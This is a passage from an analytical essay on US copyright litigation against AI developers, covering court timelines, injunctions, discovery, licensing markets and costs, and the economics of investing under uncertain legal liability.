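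The *Times* case has already slipped a long way. In a 2024 filing, the Times and other newspapers suing OpenAI said they were working towards a deadline of 20 December 2024 for gathering evidence. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that the parties did not ask for summary judgment until 4 September 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) reported that Judge Stein had moved the last replies from 16 October to 6 November. ChatGPT Is Eating the World also noted that he later gave the news publishers until 25 November to press separate claims about ChatGPT's outputs and its use of retrieved articles, with briefs on those claims due through 18 December. Any trial would come in 2027. If an appeal then takes the usual year, the appeals court would rule in 2028 or 2029, before any request for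 Supreme Court review.

Most other suits are no further along. In March 2026 the blog's *Summary Judgment Calendar for AI copyright cases* listed January 2027 as the date for the first summary judgment motions in the record labels' suit against Suno, two and a half years after the labels sued. Some judges have also told later plaintiffs to wait behind earlier cases. In December 2025 Stein ordered a group of California newspapers to explain why their suit should not wait for his rulings in the lead cases (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

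The models at issue are also becoming outdated. In October 2025 Judge Stein, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, limited the authors' proposed class action to seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o Mini. The authors had tried to add GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and any "successors", although he had told them not to add anything new when they combined their complaints. Two months later he paused Ziff Davis's claims about o1 and other models that were not yet part of the combined litigation. By the time the parties argued over fair use, OpenAI had withdrawn all seven models in the authors' case from ChatGPT.

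That fits the slow-courts argument very well, but a ruling on an old model could still set a precedent that governs new ones. A paused claim is still pending, and the authors can still bring a new suit over GPT-5. Developers also reuse data from one model to the next. If an appeals court held that training on unlicensed articles infringes copyright, a developer that carried on would find it very hard to deny that it was infringing wilfully, and the maximum damages for each work would be five times as high.

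### Cases that ended quickly

Record companies sued Napster, a service for swapping music files, in December 1999. Less than eight months later, a judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant until the court decides the case. The appeals court suspended the order after two days but upheld most of it in February 2001. Napster switched off its service that July, 19 months after the suit began, and the case never reached trial. Napster had tens of millions of users, so popularity alone did not protect it. But few businesses relied on it, and Wilf-Townsend thinks that kind of reliance will sway judges.

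*Bartz* took even less time. The authors sued in August 2024, and Judge Alsup ruled on fair use ten months later, in June 2025. He certified the class in July, and Anthropic had agreed to settle by the end of August. Davies and Naydonov had seen no reason to expect any of the AI suits to move faster than *Ross*, in which the first ruling on fair use took almost five years.

Class certification was the main reason the case ended when it did. Anthropic would ordinarily have had to wait until after the December trial to appeal, and it might then have been unable to afford the security. An appellant usually posts a bond backed by collateral for the full award and pays a yearly premium of 1% to 2%, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially "Business-Ending" Copyright Lawsuit*. An award at the ordinary statutory maximum would have required $14.5 billion in collateral. Anthropic had raised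 $17.2 billion by then, according to the newsletter, much of it in credits for cloud computing.

The same article noted that judges routinely cut enormous statutory awards, and that an appeals court threw out the previous record, a $1 billion verdict against the internet provider Cox. Anthropic might well have won a similar reduction, but it would have had to survive a slow appeal first.

ROSS closed before any ruling in its case. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, and in December the founders told customers that they were closing. ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020) blamed the suit for leaving the company unable to raise another round of funding. LawNext's *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down Under Pressure of Thomson Reuters* (2020) added that the suit had also hampered any sale of the business. ROSS had insurance for its legal costs and kept fighting in court for years after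 it stopped trading, so legal bills were probably a smaller problem than investors' unwillingness to fund a company that was being sued. The founders' account is not proof, since they had reason to blame Thomson Reuters and 2020 was a hard year for many start-ups. Still, the company closed more than four years before Judge Bibas ruled against it.

Napster and Anthropic both lost important rulings over pirated copies, where their defences were weak, and ROSS had weak finances. None of these cases shows that courts can quickly settle whether a well-funded developer may train on text it obtained lawfully. On that question, the argument that courts move too slowly has held up so far.

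### Injunctions and the destruction of models

Damages come at the end of a case, but an injunction can stop a developer much sooner. Until 2006, courts ordered patent infringers to stop almost automatically. In *eBay v. MercExchange* the Supreme Court ended that practice and required a plaintiff who wants a permanent injunction to show four things:

1. It has suffered irreparable harm.
2. Money cannot adequately make up for that harm.
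3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favours an order.
4. An order would not harm the public interest.

The appeals courts that cover New York and California apply the same approach to copyright. A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must also show that it is likely to win, which is difficult while the law on fair use is unsettled.

Rights holders who rely on lost licence fees to defeat fair use may weaken their case for an injunction. A publisher that licenses its articles to one developer will struggle to show that money cannot compensate it when another uses them without permission. The Supreme Court said in *eBay* that willingness to license does not rule out an injunction. Even so, that willingness makes damages or a continuing royalty the more natural remedy.

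The Times, which is now suing OpenAI, was once a defendant in a similar dispute. It lost *New York Times v. Tasini* in 2001, after freelance writers sued over the sale of their articles in electronic databases. The Supreme Court said its ruling did not necessarily require an injunction, and that the parties might agree on a way to pay the writers. A court could likewise rule against OpenAI without issuing an injunction and leave the parties to negotiate payment.

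Complaints against AI companies commonly ask for a permanent injunction, but attempts to get one before trial appear rare. The technology lawyer Heather Meeker keeps a list of about eighty AI suits, with notes on some of the main orders. The list mentions injunctive relief in only one suit, the music publishers' first against Anthropic. The publishers asked the court to stop Claude from reproducing their song lyrics and to keep the lyrics out of training. In January 2025 the two sides settled the part about outputs, and Anthropic agreed to keep its filters and apply them to new models. Judge Eumi Lee refused the rest in March because the publishers had not shown that training was doing them irreparable harm. She was also reluctant to protect a market for training licences before anyone had decided whether developers needed them.

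Within fifteen months of suing, the publishers got working limits on what Claude could output but none on training. One suit is weak evidence for a forecast, but the result is what we would expect under the *eBay* test. A filter is easy to describe in an order and costs a developer little, while retraining a model without certain songs is very expensive.

In its final judgment, a court can also order the destruction of infringing copies and the articles used to make them. The Times has asked for the destruction of every GPT model and training set that contains its work. It would first have to show that a model is such a copy or a means of making one, then persuade Stein that destroying it would be proportionate. A loose precedent exists outside copyright. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the photo company Everalbum to delete facial recognition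 models it had built with users' pictures. But Everalbum had agreed to this in a settlement, and its models were tiny compared with GPT-4.

An order to destroy a model matters less as companies replace their models. Destroying GPT-4o in 2029 would do OpenAI almost no harm. Destroying a dataset could do more if the company still trained on it, and the most harmful order would cover every later model trained on the same data or on an older model's output. Judge Stein has kept successor models out of the authors' case, so the authors could not easily win an order that broad there.

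### What discovery costs before any ruling

Defendants feel the effects of discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, long before a judge decides the case. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery disputes for Stein, ordered OpenAI to keep all of ChatGPT's outputs, even those users wanted to delete. Stein upheld her order in June (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit*, 2025). OpenAI had to keep saving new outputs until that autumn, when the court approved an agreement to end the requirement (*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*).

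Stein later upheld an order for 20 million chat logs (ChatGPT Is Eating the World), and in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*). By Wilf-Townsend's count, the case had more than 1,300 docket entries by May.

A company of OpenAI's size can probably tolerate the expense, but what the evidence reveals could matter much more. The plaintiffs also want OpenAI's messages with its lawyers about deleting pirated books. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) noted that the messages could expose OpenAI to billions in damages if they show that it knowingly broke the law. Stein suggested at a hearing that legal privilege might protect them. If the plaintiffs do get them, OpenAI might have good reason to settle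 years before an appeals court rules on training.

### Whether investors can ignore a slow court

The main objection to the slow-courts argument is that investors act on what they expect a court to decide, so a case that takes ten years leaves them uncertain for ten years. In City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*, Tamlin Bason, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, called unresolved copyright suits a central risk for companies preparing to go public, because the potential losses are "so hard to quantify". Even a large settlement would at least make the cost known.

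Delay lowers the present value of what a company expects to pay. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year would value a $1.5 billion payment due in seven years, the length of the *Sony* case, at about $770 million today. If the company grows quickly in the meantime, the payment will also be smaller relative to its size. But neither effect helps an investor who cannot tell whether the payment will be $1.5 billion or fifty times that, and a long case prolongs the company's exposure to the larger loss.

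How much this matters depends on how badly a company needs new money and how easily it can get it. ROSS had no financial cushion. Uber and Lyft, as City AM recalled, sold shares to the public while courts were still deciding whether their drivers were employees, a question central to their business. Anthropic is a more direct test. Bason had suggested that Anthropic could end its litigation by settling the remaining disputes, but more suits followed. According to Meeker, the music company Reservoir sued it on 21 October 2026, and owners of Elvis Presley's songs sued two days later. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Open copyright claims did not stop it from filing, although they could still lower the price investors will pay.

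Wilf-Townsend likewise saw no obvious harm to developers from the long wait over copyright, but warned that delay could be harmful in health care, where companies unsure of their liability may decide not to use AI at all. AI developers have mostly carried on training while they wait, so delay favours them, whereas a hospital that has not yet bought an AI system can put off buying it. A start-up that has not yet chosen its training data may be in a position more like the hospital's than OpenAI's.

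The argument that courts are too slow to matter is therefore only a partial answer to the case about China. Slow courts make it less likely that a ruling will cripple the leading developers before the race is decided, but they don't shorten the uncertainty that Andreessen Horowitz complained about.

### Whether Congress or the president would step in

The president would have limited power to help if a court awarded a sum that threatened to bankrupt a leading developer. Many people assume that Washington would prevent the bankruptcy, particularly after the Justice Department told Stein that the wrong rule on training would threaten national security. But a pardon covers federal crimes and does not cancel a private debt, and an executive order cannot rewrite the Copyright Act. Using section 1498 would only shift the cost to taxpayers.

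The government can also ask a court to be lenient with a company it relies on. It did so when the patent holder NTP tried to shut down the BlackBerry phone service in 2005 and 2006, arguing that federal employees needed their phones. BlackBerry's maker settled for $612.5 million before the judge decided whether to issue the injunction. Because the *eBay* test considers the public interest, government support would probably do more to prevent an order against a model than to reduce damages.

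Any real protection for AI developers would have to come from Congress, which has a mixed record. After an appeals court ruled against Sony in October 1981, members introduced bills within days to protect people who taped television at home. None had passed by the time the Supreme Court ruled for Sony more than two years later. In 2008, by contrast, Congress gave telephone companies retroactive immunity from dozens of suits over their help with warrantless surveillance, and the courts upheld the law. National security was the justification there too. However, the government had asked those companies to help, and no AI developer can claim that the government asked it to download a shadow library.

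Congress would have to act while an appeal was pending, because the Supreme Court held in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995) that Congress cannot make courts reopen final judgments. Slow appeals leave plenty of time for that. Copyright owners might still argue that Congress had taken their property by wiping out claims they already held, and could demand compensation.

The votes may well not exist. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, and three senior House Democrats have already attacked the Justice Department's position. Some Republicans also side with rights holders. Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by a language model, reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 would declare that training is not fair use. A compromise might cap damages and require developers to pay for licences, but that is a guess. A developer could not safely borrow against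 the prospect of such a compromise, and a bondholder would want collateral long before Congress voted.

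## The case that paying for training data would not slow development

Rights holders say that if courts make developers pay for the works they train on, the bill would be an ordinary expense, like chips, electricity and engineers. The Copyright Alliance and the Authors Guild both argued this in comments that appear in the U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report on AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. The Alliance called licensing "a normal cost of doing business", and the Guild asked why authors' work should be free when AI companies spend billions on computing power. Developers had objected that they use too many works to ask permission for each. The Alliance replied that excusing copying because of its volume would only encourage infringers to copy more.

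The comparison with chips is a good one as far as money goes, because a developer that can spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres can probably afford to pay for books. But only a few companies make advanced chips, and a buyer can ask each of them for a price. Written works have millions of owners, many of whom nobody can trace, and any of them may refuse to sell. Whether paying would slow development therefore depends on how long it takes to get permission as well as on the size of the fees.

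### Culture, jobs and military data

Some Republicans have rejected the industry's argument about China. In July 2025, a week before President Trump called paying for every book "not doable", Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a Senate hearing on AI companies' use of copyrighted works. He described their copying as the largest theft of intellectual property in American history. The novelist David Baldacci testified that ChatGPT could produce plots much like his own. Days later Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let people sue companies for training on their copyrighted works without express consent. The hearing focused on piracy and produced little evidence about what licences would cost.

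In *AI's national security facade threatens American intellectual property*, published in the conservative magazine Human Events, Chamberlain (2025) attacked the security argument. Chamberlain argued that military AI needs specialised data, such as decades of satellite images and weather records, more than it needs novels and television. Commercial language models, in Chamberlain's view, are often poorly suited to defence work because they invent facts and misunderstand specialist terms. Chamberlain also argued that companies that cared about security would help make government data machine-readable.

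This argument is only partly convincing. Developers usually build a specialised language model by fine-tuning, or further training, a general model that has already learned from a vast range of text. The US Defense Department also wants the general models themselves, and in mid-2025 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Still, the military's interest in general models does not show that those models need any particular novelist's books.

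Chamberlain also counts the creative industries as a national asset, with 2.3 million jobs, $229 billion in wages and a $37 billion trade surplus. American films help military recruitment and win the country admirers abroad. These figures give the size of the industries, but the article doesn't estimate the relevant number, which is how much smaller they would be if training stayed free.

### The licensing market in late 2026

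Rights holders' best evidence is that developers already pay. Nearly twenty media groups had signed deals with OpenAI by December 2025, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's survey *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). Anthropic signed its first paid agreement with a news publisher, the Associated Press, in November 2026 (Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*). The same month, Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported a multi-year agreement between Meta and Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue and The New Yorker.

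Most contracts are confidential, but some prices have appeared in company accounts and the press. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported the price of the largest news deal in the table, between OpenAI and News Corp. The figure for the Belgian publisher Mediahuis comes from a press report listed in *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026).

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price | What the buyer gets |
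|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Training, and display of summaries and excerpts |
| News Corp | OpenAI | Over $250 million in five years, partly in credits | Access to paywalled articles, and display in answers |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year | Live access to users' posts, including for training |
| Shutterstock | Several developers | $104 million in 2023 | Images and descriptions, mainly for training |
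| Wiley | Several developers | $44 million expected | Academic books, for training |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 a book for three years | Selected non-fiction, for training |
| Publishers in Comet Plus | Perplexity | Pool of $42.5 million | Use in a browser and its search results |
| Mediahuis | Google | €40 million | Not public |

Many of these prices cover more than training. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news has to fetch today's articles, and fair use is a weaker defence when the chatbot shows passages to its users. Developers may pay for these uses even if they are confident they can train for free. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who tracks the deals, had logged 99 by September 2026 and found that training was becoming a smaller part of them.

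Collective schemes are growing in the same part of the market. Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective in November, for articles it uses in AI search (Guaglione 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The collective's payments depend on how an AI product uses an article and whether it credits the publisher, so an article used to check a fact may earn less than one used more prominently (Deck 2026, in a Nieman Lab item of the same title). Microsoft has been building a marketplace that pays publishers when its Copilot assistant uses their work. Another scheme, Really Simple Licensing, lets websites set their own terms for payment and credit.

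Individual authors have seen much less of this money. A blogger called posth, who has worked in content licensing for more than twenty years, doubts that a real market for AI licences exists, because developers have little budget for meaningful payments per work and most creators have never had a concrete offer. The deals show that some owners of large collections can sell at a price developers will accept, but they are much weaker evidence of what training rights alone would cost.

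### What the Copyright Office concluded

The U.S. Copyright Office found that voluntary licensing works for some kinds of content, and that it seemed most promising for popular music, stock photographs and other valuable collections with few owners. The Office would not say that licences could meet every developer's needs. It thought licensing might be particularly hard for reviews, blog posts and similar works whose authors never expected payment. It also thought a developer would find fair use harder to claim if it could have bought a licence, and easier if licensing was impossible.

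That gives developers a reason to avoid signing training licences, since each one is evidence that a market for them exists. This may be one reason their deals increasingly leave out training, though the 2025 rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta are a simpler explanation.

The Office also warned that unsettled law may distort the licensing market. Some companies may have bought licences to avoid legal risk, while others relied on fair use and bought none. Today's prices are therefore a poor guide to what developers would pay under a clear rule. Publishers could ask for more if an appeals court held that training needs permission. If it held that training doesn't, many could sell only access to their material and the right to display it.

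The Office concluded that the United States would best keep its lead in AI by supporting both its technology and creative industries. It noted that the uses most critical to competitiveness, such as analysis and research, are unlikely to replace the works a model learned from. But this distinction is hard to apply to a frontier model, because the same system can analyse laboratory data and write a romance novel. The Office's conclusion about leadership is a policy judgement, since it gave no estimate of what licences would cost American developers or how far they might fall behind.

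The report isn't binding, and as of July 2026 it existed only in a pre-publication version. Soon after the report appeared, the Trump administration tried to remove the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter. On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court let her remain in office while the dispute continues. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) thinks she could now publish a final version, which might carry some weight with judges and Congress.

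### Whether licensing can reach the scale of the web

The strongest objection comes from Matthew Sag, who supported OpenAI's side before Judge Stein. Sag (2025) argued in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that licensing deals with large copyright owners can never supply enough text for a frontier model. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Sag calculated that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write that much, and that the text would still lack the variety a general model needs.

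Licensing from more publishers helps only a little, because few owners control large collections and the rest of the text belongs to millions of people who have never licensed anything. Sag puts the value of any single work to a model at close to zero, which is less than the cost of finding its author and agreeing on a price. Some of the best-known sellers also do not own the copyright in what they sell. Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts, so Reddit could not sue Google for infringing it, and Google is paying Reddit largely for reliable access.

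Rights holders answer that they can license their works collectively. ASCAP, which represents songwriters and music publishers, sells broadcasters and bars a single licence for its whole catalogue. Sag replies that ASCAP can divide its income because it has data on which songs people play, whereas nobody can reliably trace which works shaped a language model's answer. A collecting body for AI would have little choice but to pay the same amount for every work. If it split $2 billion among 20 billion works, each would earn ten cents, less than ASCAP's one-dollar minimum for direct deposit. The Internet Licensing Collective can avoid this problem because a search system can record which articles it fetched, but those records do not help divide payments for training.

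This is a serious objection to collective licensing as a way to support writers, but a much weaker argument that licensing would slow American AI. A developer that has permission at a price it can afford can train just as fast even if the collecting body distributes the money badly. Sag says such a body would work more like a tax, and companies routinely plan for taxes.

The harder problem is permission, because a voluntary collective can license only the works of its members. Two kinds of scheme could cover everyone else:

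- Under a compulsory licence, the law lets anyone use a work without the owner's consent for a set fee. The United States has had one since 1909 for recording songs, originally for player pianos.
- Under extended collective licensing, an organisation that represents many owners of one kind of work may license all works of that kind. Owners who object can opt out, and the organisation negotiates the price.

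Most rights holders reject compulsory licences. In comments to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Copyright Alliance argued that such licences destroy the incentive to create, and music publishers called them an extreme remedy. Technology companies also disliked them, because they think training needs no licence. The Alliance would tolerate extended licensing only for an industry that broadly wanted it. The Office recommended leaving the market alone for now and trying extended licensing where the market fails. It also asked the Justice Department for guidance, because authors who set a price together risk an antitrust suit.

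Rights holders therefore have an answer to the problem of scale, but it relies on a kind of law that most of them oppose. Some advocates for publishers argue more modestly that developers should license professional works and treat the rest of the internet as a separate question. This approach fits the rules on damages, because statutory damages depend on registration and few people register casual writing such as restaurant reviews. The works that could bankrupt a developer are mostly those with identifiable owners, which are also the easiest to license. If an appeals court ruled against training in general, a developer that had licensed only professional works would still be infringing the copyright in the other works it used, but few of their owners would have much reason to sue.

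### India's proposal for a mandatory licence

India has considered the most ambitious compulsory scheme. In December 2025 a government committee proposed letting developers train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, without the owner's consent, in return for royalties set by law (LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*). A new body would collect the royalties, and according to The Hindu, developers would owe nothing until they commercialised a model. The committee rejected a text-and-data-mining exception for commercial developers. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association and a member of the committee, dissented and asked for such an exception with an opt-out (Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India*).

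Under such a licence, developers would not need to find authors and get their permission, and a start-up could train its first model without paying in advance. The effect on development would still depend largely on the rate, since a royalty that took most of a model's revenue would stop development just as a ban would.

The proposal has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026, but by October it had not produced one and had stopped communicating, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court has leaned towards allowing training without a licence. In July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused the news agency ANI's request to restrain OpenAI, Thyagarajan reported in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. The judge provisionally found that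 the training fell within an existing copyright exception. He also said that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from multiple sources. That objection does not apply to the committee's scheme, which would use a single licence for everything.

### What a year of licences might cost

The published prices allow a rough estimate of a developer's yearly bill. The table below uses three of them: the upper figure for the Times's deal with Amazon, the price Microsoft pays HarperCollins, and one dollar per work, the smallest sum ASCAP will deposit. The HarperCollins price is a better guide for books than the $3,000 in the *Bartz* settlement, because that settlement paid for past piracy.

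The table compares each bill with two budgets. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, most of it for data centres and servers, including those that run its social networks. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Frontier developers have since raised their budgets steeply, so the OpenAI figure now represents a smaller company's budget.

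| What the developer licenses | Price | Yearly bill | Share of $72 billion | Share of $7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 news publishers | $25 million a year each | $2.5 billion | 3% | 36% |
| The 482,460 books in the *Bartz* settlement | $5,000 each for three years | $0.8 billion | 1% | 11% |
| 7 million books | $5,000 each for three years | $11.7 billion | 16% | 167% |
| 20 billion web pages and posts | $1 a year each | $20 billion | 28% | 286% |

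The first two rows total $3.3 billion a year, or less than 5% of Meta's budget. That figure is probably too high, because few publishers could charge as much as the Times. Even at double the price, the total would be less than 10% of the budget.

The cost depends mainly on how many works need a licence. Licensing all seven million files that Anthropic downloaded, many of them duplicates, would cost more than fourteen times as much as licensing only the books in the settlement. Paying one dollar for each web page would cost more than everything else in the table combined. Technology companies told the U.S. Copyright Office that an effective model needs tens of billions of works, and Andreessen Horowitz's forecast of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year follows from paying each owner a few dollars. Rights holders who call licensing affordable are usually thinking of the smaller purchases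 in the first two rows.

The delay from these fees can be estimated by assuming that a developer's computing budget doubles every year and that licence fees come entirely out of it. Losing 4.6% of the budget, the share for the first two rows, would delay a company with Meta's resources by about 25 days. Losing 28% would delay it by nearly six months. The smaller company would have to give up almost half its computing budget for the first two rows alone, and could not pay for the last one at all. Licensing professional works would thus be a modest cost for the largest developers and a heavy one for their smaller rivals, unless sellers charged small companies less.

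Rights holders might well offer terms that young companies can afford, since no publisher gains from a price its customer can't pay. Several rights holders suggested to the U.S. Copyright Office that a young company could pay a share of later revenue instead of an upfront fee. The estimate also leaves out the time spent negotiating. A hundred contracts could take a company's lawyers many months, though the developer can keep training on the data it already has in the meantime.

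### A known fee and an unknown liability

A company can budget for a known fee, borrow against its remaining income and pass some of the cost on to customers. A possible court award is much harder to plan for, even when it costs the same on average. A lender might finance a company that owed $1.45 billion for licences, but refuse one that faced a one-in-fifty chance of a $72 billion award, or charge it much higher interest.

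Shareholders may still prefer the risk of a lawsuit to buying licences, because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If the company is worth $30 billion, a one-in-fifty chance of bankruptcy costs them $600 million on average, less than half the price of the licences. Unpaid authors and lenders would bear the rest of the loss. A start-up with no revenue also has reason to prefer the lawsuit, since it would have to pay for a licence now but for an award only years later. So replacing legal risk with a fee would probably make investment steadier, but would not always increase it.

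A new licence also leaves claims over past copying open unless the owner agrees to release them. The Authors Guild has proposed an extended collective licence that would pay owners for past training but let them opt out and keep their right to sue. This would replace most of the unknown liability with a known fee, but the owners with the strongest claims would have the most reason to opt out.

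## How uncertain liability changes a decision to invest

A company that may lose a lawsuit years from now has to decide today whether to build the product in dispute. In models that economists have developed since the 1980s, legal risk can make a company too cautious or too bold, or lead it to wait. The result depends on how much the company could lose, how much of that it would actually have to pay, and how much delay would cost.

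An invented example shows most of these effects. Suppose a developer can train a model for $10 billion and expects it to bring in $16 billion. There is a 20% chance that a court will later rule against training on the disputed works. That ruling would impose $20 billion in costs on any developer that had already invested, and would make later investment pointless.

The expected liability is the chance of the ruling multiplied by its cost, or $4 billion. Investing now is worth 16 − 10 − 4 = $2 billion on average, compared with $6 billion without legal risk. A developer that cares only about averages would still go ahead, but it would give up a model that brought in only $13 billion, because that model would lose $1 billion on average.

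Giving up the weaker model can be a good result. If training it would harm copyright owners by $4 billion, the model would cost society more than it returned. Economists have traditionally recommended setting damages by dividing the harm by the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay. With a 20% chance, the award for $4 billion of harm would be $20 billion. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) traced this rule back to Jeremy Bentham but showed that it gives the right answer only in special cases. If the harm were only $400 million, a $20 billion award would be ten times what the rule recommends. Since statutory damages require no proof of harm, they could be far too high or too low.

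In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the law professors Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov argued that less predictable penalties do not harm a company that cares only about averages, provided that the average penalty stays the same and the variation is unrelated to the company's efforts to comply. An unclear rule does hurt such a company if penalties rise with the seriousness of the violation, because the company pays more the further it exceeds the limit but gains nothing extra by staying well within it. American copyright law partly fits that description, because the maximum award is five times higher for wilful infringement. Businesses seem willing to pay for clarity. In a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, cited by Baker and Raskolnikov, three quarters would have accepted higher taxes in return for clearer rules on tax planning.

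### The value of waiting

The example so far has assumed that the developer must invest now or never. If it can instead wait for the ruling at no cost, it will invest only if the court allows the training. Waiting is therefore worth 80% of $6 billion, or $4.8 billion, which is $2.8 billion more than investing now. The whole gain comes from avoiding the 20% chance of losing $14 billion.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) illustrates the principle with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and will stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $300. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth $386. Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest whenever the expected return covers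 the cost. A firm that followed this rule would build at once, which would be a mistake because it would lose the chance to decide against building if the price fell.

*The New Option View of Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) is a simple introduction to the theory that the right to invest later resembles a financial option to buy a share. The theory requires only that the company can't get its money back and can delay the decision, so it applies even to companies that don't dislike risk. Pindyck concluded that a government that wants more investment may achieve more with stable and credible policies than with tax incentives.

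A known fee gives a developer no reason to wait. If every developer had to pay $4 billion for data whenever it trained, investing would be worth $2 billion now and no more later. Uncertainty can therefore delay investment even when it leaves the average cost unchanged. This is the best theoretical support for Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that even potential liability does damage.

When delay is free, the probability of a ruling against the training doesn't affect the choice. Early and late investors both earn $6 billion if the court allows the training, so their results differ only if it doesn't. Waiting is better whenever the ruling would cost an early investor more than the $6 billion profit. Even a 1% chance of losing $20 billion would justify waiting.

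But a frontier developer usually loses something by waiting. Pindyck noted that a firm may have to invest quickly to get in ahead of its rivals, and that the value of waiting shrinks as the losses from delay grow. In the example, waiting is no longer better once delay destroys about 22% of the return. At that point it is worth 0.8 × (12.5 − 10) = 2, the same as investing immediately. A model that lost 2% of its return each month would get there in about a year, and an appeals court is unlikely to rule on OpenAI's training before 2028. The theory therefore predicts that developers in a close race will go ahead, especially if courts are slow, because they would have to wait longer for an answer.

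The example also overstates how much money a developer couldn't recover. The developer can't get back what it spent on a training run, but it can use the same data centre to train another model on different data. So legal risk over one set of works should delay training runs more than data centre construction.

### Companies that cannot pay

Shareholders cannot lose more than their company is worth, so some may prefer risking a lawsuit to paying for a licence. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this limit changes the behaviour of anyone who could not pay an award in full.

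Suppose creditors could collect only $5 billion from the developer in the example, because its owners had already withdrawn the rest of its money. Its expected liability falls to 20% of $5 billion, or $1 billion. Investing now is then worth $5 billion, which is more than waiting is worth even if delay costs nothing. The developer is just as likely to lose in court, but copyright owners now bear $3 billion of the expected loss.

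| Situation | Value of investing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can pay in full, and delay is free | $2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| The developer can pay in full, and delay destroys 22% of the return | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| The developer can pay in full, and delay destroys 30% of the return | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Creditors can reach only $5 billion, and delay is free | $5 billion | $4.8 billion |
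| Every developer owes a known fee of $4 billion, and delay is free | $2 billion | $2 billion |

Shavell argued that such companies take on projects they should avoid and also take too little care. A model that brought in $12 billion would lose $2 billion on average if the developer had to pay every award in full, but these companies' owners would expect to make $1 billion from it. As for care, a developer that had to train now, and that would have to pay every award in full, would give up as much as $4 billion of its return to remove the legal risk by avoiding the disputed works. The company with only $5 billion at stake would give up no more than $1 billion. Large, established companies should therefore be more careful about data than small ones, other things being equal.

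Voluntary insurance is unlikely to solve the problem. Someone with $30,000 in assets who bought full cover for a $100,000 liability would spend 70% of the premium on losses that other people would otherwise bear. A law could require companies to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warned that such rules may keep out parties with few assets, including some whose activities would be worthwhile.

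Investors can have the same effect without any law. New money in a company facing a lawsuit adds to what the plaintiffs could collect, so a new investor may refuse to invest or demand a much larger share of the company. A start-up that already has funding may gamble on disputed data, while one that still needs money may find no backers, as ROSS said happened to it. We can't determine from theory alone which is more common.

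### Vague rules and cautious choices of data

Fair use adds another difficulty because developers don't know exactly which uses a court will consider fair. Calfee and Craswell studied this problem in a 1985 working paper for the Federal Trade Commission and in a 1986 article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.

In the model in their working paper, a defendant chooses an amount x of some risky activity, such as running trains whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields. B(x) is the benefit to the defendant, L(x) is the harm to others, and F(x) is the chance that a court will find x excessive. If a defendant who loses must pay for all the harm, its expected gain is:

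B(x) − F(x)L(x)

The best amount for society, x*, is the point at which a little more activity adds as much harm as benefit. A defendant at that point expects to gain the following from each further unit of activity, with the prime marks denoting rates of increase:

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

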